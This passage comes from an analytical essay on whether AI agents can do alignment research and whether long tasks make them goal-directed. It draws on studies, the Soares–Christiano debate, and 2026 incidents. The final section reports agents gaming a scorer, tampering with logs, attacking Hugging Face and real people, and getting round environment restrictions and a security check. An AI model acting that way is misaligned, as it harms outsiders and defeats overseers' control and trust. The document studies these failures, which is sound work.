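The approach works only for faults that someone has built a benchmark for. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work, because testing hundreds of ideas would take agents too long. A fixed score did not prevent all cheating. A monitor detected it in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly when agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

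### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

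The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper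 arguing that no good detector of the kind it had looked for existed. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

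Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had nearly all the same problems, so the result probably doesn't depend on a single model.

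The agents in this study failed mainly at judgements about how to do the research, since the authors had already chosen the questions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Aligning Autoresearch* when they asked an agent to build a benchmark for other research agents. A benchmark is useful only if it is hard and valid, so Li and colleagues had AI models attempt each version while AI judges checked it for faults such as leaked answers.

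When the agent worked alone, its benchmark was too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Li and colleagues then asked for a benchmark about whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent produced from a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 on the version it produced from detailed instructions and selected source material. On a second subject, detailed help made less difference, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4. The comparison with the unaided agent is weak because it rests on a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. The detailed instructions were also supplied with the source material, so it isn't clear which helped more.

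In another project, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds, and Li and colleagues split the run in two. One copy continued alone. A person told the other to give the models a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade the repaired code by how it behaves. The model that built the benchmark scored 88.1 on the version it made alone and 64.2 on the version it made with help. All three instructions concerned how to build the benchmark, not what it should measure.

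Li and colleagues found that a brief aim helped little and that advice on method helped a lot, which is a problem for the idea that people can set the aim and leave the method to an assistant. But Chen and colleagues found that expert ideas about method made no difference, most likely because their agents could use a trustworthy score to check which methods worked, whereas Li's agent had to build the measure itself. Judgement therefore seems easiest to separate from the rest of the work when people can express it as a score.

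### What the companies report

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published self-reported figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI says it now has its "research intern", but people intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure does not measure how much judgement each intervention took, but it suggests that the original instructions were often not enough.

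Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's automation scale and counts Claude as "leading" the work at level 4, where a person mainly supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above. At level 3, Claude does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic put no area at level 5, where Claude would work without people.

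A rise in this index could mean that Claude's judgement has improved, but it could also mean that staff wrote better requests or gave Claude more of the work that is easy to specify. In a separate study of its coding agent, Anthropic found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. This does divide the work, but many of the choices in the lie-detection example, including the baseline, are decisions about how to do it.

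The volume of work also limits how many of these decisions people can check. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. It argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than AI's intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If this is right, a company that wants people to keep making the hard judgements needs to hire and organise enough staff before the agents' output grows further.

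### Whether the gap in judgement will last

These results may mean that execution and judgement are separable in principle, in which case people could keep making the judgements while agents continue to improve at execution. Or the two may look separate only because present models are still weak at judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran complicated experiments competently and still misjudged what the experiments showed, which offers some support for separating the two tasks. But this result covers only two models in 2026, and it does not show that a model could become much better at running experiments without also becoming better at judging them.

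Models' judgement also appears to be improving. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a newer model was better than an older one at choosing the next step in research, though only in cases where a researcher had gone wrong. gentic.news reports from the same publication that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points to 76% in May 2026. As Kirgis and colleagues note, a language model judged those sessions, so the figure is weaker evidence than an expert review. Kirgis and colleagues also got better work from Opus 4.8 when they let it reason at length. Li and colleagues expect people's contribution to benchmark design to change as models become stronger.

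Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train better judgement by using AI reviewers, like the one in their own set-up, to reward good research. Their reviewer never accepted a draft. However, both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The second reading is more plausible for judgements that later results can check, such as whether an experiment was worth running, because developers can train a model on many such cases. It is less certain for judgements that are hard to supervise, such as whether a test on today's models is good evidence about much stronger ones, because nobody has reliable answers to train on. Models may therefore become good at most of the judgement in ordinary experiments but remain unreliable on the questions that matter most for alignment.

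Even if agents' judgement improved, a team could still keep their assignments narrow by choosing its own questions, designing its own measures and deciding when to stop. But the agents would no longer need the team's help with most decisions, so keeping this limit would depend on the team's willingness to work more slowly than it could.

Whether an agent with research judgement can keep its reasoning narrow depends on how developers train that judgement. An agent can learn to recognise a weak baseline without thinking about the people who will read its report. But if its training rewards conclusions that reviewers approve of, it has an incentive to learn to predict what they will accept. Predicting people is part of the strategic cognition that pessimists want to keep out of a research assistant.

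## Whether longer tasks turn a tool into a goal-directed agent

Soares thinks long tasks would make an agent goal-directed whether or not its training rewarded reviewers' approval. If he is right, narrow assignments offer less protection than they seem to, because a task can be well specified and still take weeks.

### Steering back to the target

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) in reply to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. They asked when people who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. He answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

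Long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that drifted towards a new target at every obstacle would hardly ever finish, so one that finishes reliably must be good at noticing what has gone wrong, finding a way round it and returning to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. In an example Soares borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The property comes in degrees, and a chess program has some of it because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

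Karnofsky's suggestion that people ask a tool for the whole plan and carry it out themselves fails as a way to avoid building such a system when the task is something like a series of biological experiments. Soares had explained why in an earlier comment. Each result affects which experiment should come next, so a complete plan is a tree with a branch for every possible result. If each experiment has three possible results and the project takes twenty experiments, the tree has about 3.5 billion paths. The planner would also run out of time, because a surprising result often requires rethinking the theory, and the planner would have to do this for billions of results that never occur, while a reasoner that waits for the real results has to understand only twenty.

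A tool asked for such a plan could therefore respond in four ways. It could report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time. It could return a plan that includes running a reasoner on the results as they arrive, which people would then have to align. Or it could ask for each observation in turn and return only the next action, which people would usually be unable to evaluate. In that case they would have to align the tool itself, and Soares thought that calling it an oracle would only make them less worried than they should be.

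Soares also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that a system that performs well on a training target must pursue something robustly, but not necessarily that target. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and it gave them a liking for good meals and admiring friends because these used to help them do so. People later invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks might similarly pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training. If developers discovered this late, they would already have built a system that excels at removing obstacles, and their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle. Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* describes an AI that treats slow reviewers as obstacles in much the same way.

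### Whether a new prompt can change the target

Christiano objected in the comments that this definition of wanting is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" and adapts its answers when something goes wrong. It might want X, or it might only be good at predicting the results of actions, in which case it would do equally well if asked about Y. People could then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI will resist control depend on people being unable to choose or test what it wants, and Soares's definition does not imply this. Christiano thought the argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between the two meanings of "want".

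He also pointed out that AI systems were already handling longer and longer tasks without seeming to want anything in the dangerous sense, and thought Soares should count this as some evidence against his view. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He himself expected that a system that gets high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something closely tied to it, and that this becomes more likely as systems become more competent. He didn't think the length of the task mattered much.

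One of Soares's defenders replied that the post claims only that ability on long tasks goes with wanting things, and that whether people can see and control what an AI wants is a separate question. The defender said that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe but would still want something, and agreed that developers would be in fairly good shape if they could keep an AI's reasoning readable up to human-level ability and beyond. Christiano answered that if language models already want things in this sense whenever somebody prompts them, it is unclear what Soares meant when he said they don't seem to want things.

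Another defender brought up the biological experiments, and a critic asked why people couldn't just ask the system for the next action after each result. For a six-month project, a person could review each hour of work and rate how well it seemed to serve the long-term aim. The AI would learn to take actions that a reviewer expects to turn out well, and its training wouldn't directly reward it for what happens six months later. The critic compared this to a company, which can pursue long-term plans through employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers this month. He conceded that this approach might greatly reduce performance, and that his argument would fail if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning.

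AI companies have since done a great deal of this training, but the length of the training tasks may matter too. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's proposal in 2019, argued in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, not a year. He expected this to teach models to grab short-term reward, not to give them the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power.

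Both sides accept that a system doing long tasks must keep returning to a target. They disagree about whether people will be able to set that target and tell what it is, and about whether longer tasks make this harder than general competence already does. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment. One commenter gave 70% odds that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would rate at least as highly as novels picked at random from an American bookshop. He was also fairly confident that a system that was still basically a tool could do it. Another replied that nobody knew how to measure whether something is "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

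A later reviewer on the same page as Soares's post accepts the connection between long tasks and wanting but lists three ways the outcome could still be safe. An AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers could shape the AI's desire to finish its task so that it doesn't extend to betraying them. Or they could avoid building AIs that carry out long tasks alone, for example by keeping people in the loop. The third option is a version of narrow assistance, and the reviewer notes that economic pressure works against it.

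### How much longer the tasks have become

Since this exchange, models have become capable of much longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about twelve hours and Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen or more. The horizon grew more than 250-fold in about three years. In the January table, it doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a slower recent doubling time of roughly four months.

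The recent figures are uncertain. The ones given here for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction to its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers estimates above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The kind of task matters more to Soares's argument than these corrections do. METR's standard tasks are well specified, and a program that takes an expert sixteen hours to write may involve fewer surprises than an afternoon spent persuading a laboratory to repeat an experiment. So the growth in time horizons shows that models can now do much more work in one run, but it is weaker evidence that they can keep pursuing a target through the kind of disorder Soares described.

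### What a long goal requires an agent to know

A system can hardly get around obstacles without some idea of what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and the chance that an action leads to a particular next state depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. The agent's goal is either a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. One of their examples is a robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

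The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and *δ* the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often on every goal of that length or shorter. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most:

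|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals but can achieve only one. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. For example, the choice might be between making an action succeed at most thirty times in a hundred tries and making it succeed more often than that. By moving the threshold until the agent changes its choice, an observer can estimate how often the action succeeds. That information must already be in the agent's way of choosing, so Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent contains a model of its environment.

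Suppose a training run crashes half the time in a certain configuration, and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can manage sequences of up to 11 sub-goals, the error bound is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so its internal model's estimate of the crash probability could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. For sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, which narrows the range to 43% to 57%. Increasing the number of sub-goals after the first from 10 to 100 therefore reduces the permitted error by a factor of about three.

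A poor agent also needs an accurate model if its goals contain enough sub-goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but on sequences of 1,001 sub-goals, has an error bound of about 0.07. Rare events are an exception. With 101 sub-goals and the original 90%, the error bound for an event with a 1% chance is about 1.5 percentage points. This is more than the chance itself, so the agent's model may contain no information about the event.

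Task length matters because the result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent, which only has to reach its goal immediately after its first action, can perform perfectly without having learned anything about the odds. This somewhat supports limiting an assistant to single steps, but a harness can link single steps into a long project, as it could with Bengio's predictor. The theorem would then apply to the whole system if that system met the theorem's conditions.

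Real agents don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Richens and colleagues could still recover the odds with a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem suggests. They don't know what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its environment, which is nearly always the case for researchers.

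The theorem supports less of Soares's argument than its title might suggest, because the model only has to cover the environment in which the agent acts. An agent that trains small models on a sealed computer has to predict crashes and test scores, but not people. It would have to predict people if its goals included getting a reviewer to accept a report, because the reviewer would then be part of its environment. Keeping an assistant's means narrow could therefore also limit how much it has to know about people, as long as its training doesn't teach it about them anyway.

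We can't infer anything about the agent's own goals from this result, because Richens and colleagues assume an agent that pursues whatever goal somebody gives it, like the system Christiano describes, which a new prompt can redirect. They show that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also see a safety benefit, because people might extract the world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans before it acts.

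### Scattered errors and steady pursuit

If long tasks made systems more goal-directed, their failures might become more consistent, with the same wrong aim pursued each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this by running models many times on the same question and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different wrong option each time has mostly variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A better model can be more incoherent. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error drops from 10 to 4, but incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

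Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about equally accurate.

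Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

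Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. For a research assistant, that would make ruined experiments a bigger concern than deliberate scheming. The results support this conclusion for 2025 models on questions with known answers, but they conflict with Soares less than they appear to. He argued that systems which succeed at long tasks must keep returning to a target, whereas this study measures how systems fail. A system that hasn't learned to return to its target would make scattered errors like the ones the study found.

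The study also shows how developers could reduce the scatter. Averaging several answers to the same question cut variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and letting models reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo. Without some other correction, variance builds up over the course of a task. A developer who wants an assistant to finish month-long projects therefore has to add one, and Soares used "wanting" to describe a system that detects when it has gone off course and returns.

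These results have two further limits. First, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought the models had been trained towards roughly the right objective, and they worry that bias would dominate where developers had specified the objective badly. Many objectives in alignment research are hard to specify. Second, varied behaviour doesn't rule out a single aim, since an agent might try a different way to achieve it on each attempt.

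Other evidence suggests that adaptability matters a lot. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple automatic tests of abilities they expected long tasks to depend on, such as persistence and adaptability. They compared agents' results on these tests with the agents' scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing software. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that took about ten steps was strongly correlated with many that took hundreds.

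This fits the first part of Soares's argument, in which success at long tasks depends on coping with obstacles. But a correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that adaptability causes the success, since most benchmark scores rise together. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores, though correct, had large error bars. Their tests also can't distinguish an agent that adapts to do what it was told from one that adapts to pursue something else.

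### When agents went beyond their instructions

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of what agents pursue when they run for a long time outside ordinary experiments. Two happened in cybersecurity tests, where people had asked agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, so those two are weaker evidence about research assistants than about long-running agents in general.

The larger one is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days researching together how to get the scoring program to accept the cheats,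 and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the agents attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scoring program worked.

These agents went beyond their assignment by attacking an outside company, but they did so to get a good score on the test they had been given. This fits both Christiano's expectation that trained systems will seek reward or something close to it and Soares's claim that the target may only be a correlate of what developers intended. The agents' persistence is more striking than their target. When the scorer rejected their cheat, they organised a research project, whereas a system seeking only an easy score could have given up.

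The investigators quote one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which weakens their evidence about the agents' motives.

The other cybersecurity case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran seven models on cyber challenges in late July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

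Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. AISI still called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person, which nobody had specifically requested.

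The challenge was to attack systems, and the agents most likely pursued it too far, apparently extending it to the wrong targets. How serious this is depends partly on how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, which the technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, leaves uncertain. The model may have misjudged the boundary of the exercise and taken these people for part of it, or it may have known they were real and put the challenge ahead of them.

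Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal that people set for it. Value alignment is whether it acts reasonably when that goal is unclear, conflicts with another, or arises in an unfamiliar setting. An agent that attacks an outsider to solve a challenge may have good goal alignment but poor value alignment. This combination has more chances to cause trouble in a longer task, which brings more situations that the instructions didn't cover. Pachocki also expects some future agents to stop being tools in any useful sense and pursue their own objectives, which would be a failure of both kinds of alignment.

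The third incident is the closest to research assistance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI also gave it a public research challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's internal chat, but the challenge's rules called for participants to publish them. The model followed the challenge's rules. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up, and posted the result on a public website.

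Here the agent pursued its assignment too far, or at least followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. It had no evident aim beyond completing the challenge. The case still counts against relying on prompts, because explicit instructions about where to post didn't stop the model. Correcting a mistake after the fact may not be enough either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

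In another run, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was getting round the check. Somebody reading along could therefore have stopped it, which supports the hope that readable reasoning will keep an agent's aims visible. But people had set the check as a limit, and the model worked around it, much as Soares predicted.

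OpenAI paused internal use of the model and explained the problem partly as forgetting. Its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and the model stayed aligned for longer after it was trained to remember them. This is closer to the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured than to a hidden goal. Over a long run, an agent may be more likely to forget its limits than its target, because the work keeps reminding it of the target, while a restriction may appear only once, at the start. Training and reminders can help a lot if forgetting is the main problem, but they would help much less with a model that remembers the restriction and looks for a way round it, as this one did with the security check.

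The incident is also a problem for the proposal to review long projects an hour at a time. OpenAI found that each action in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, and that a capable model can learn what an approval system misses. It now uses a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it until a person has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, over the several weeks to late July, saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.
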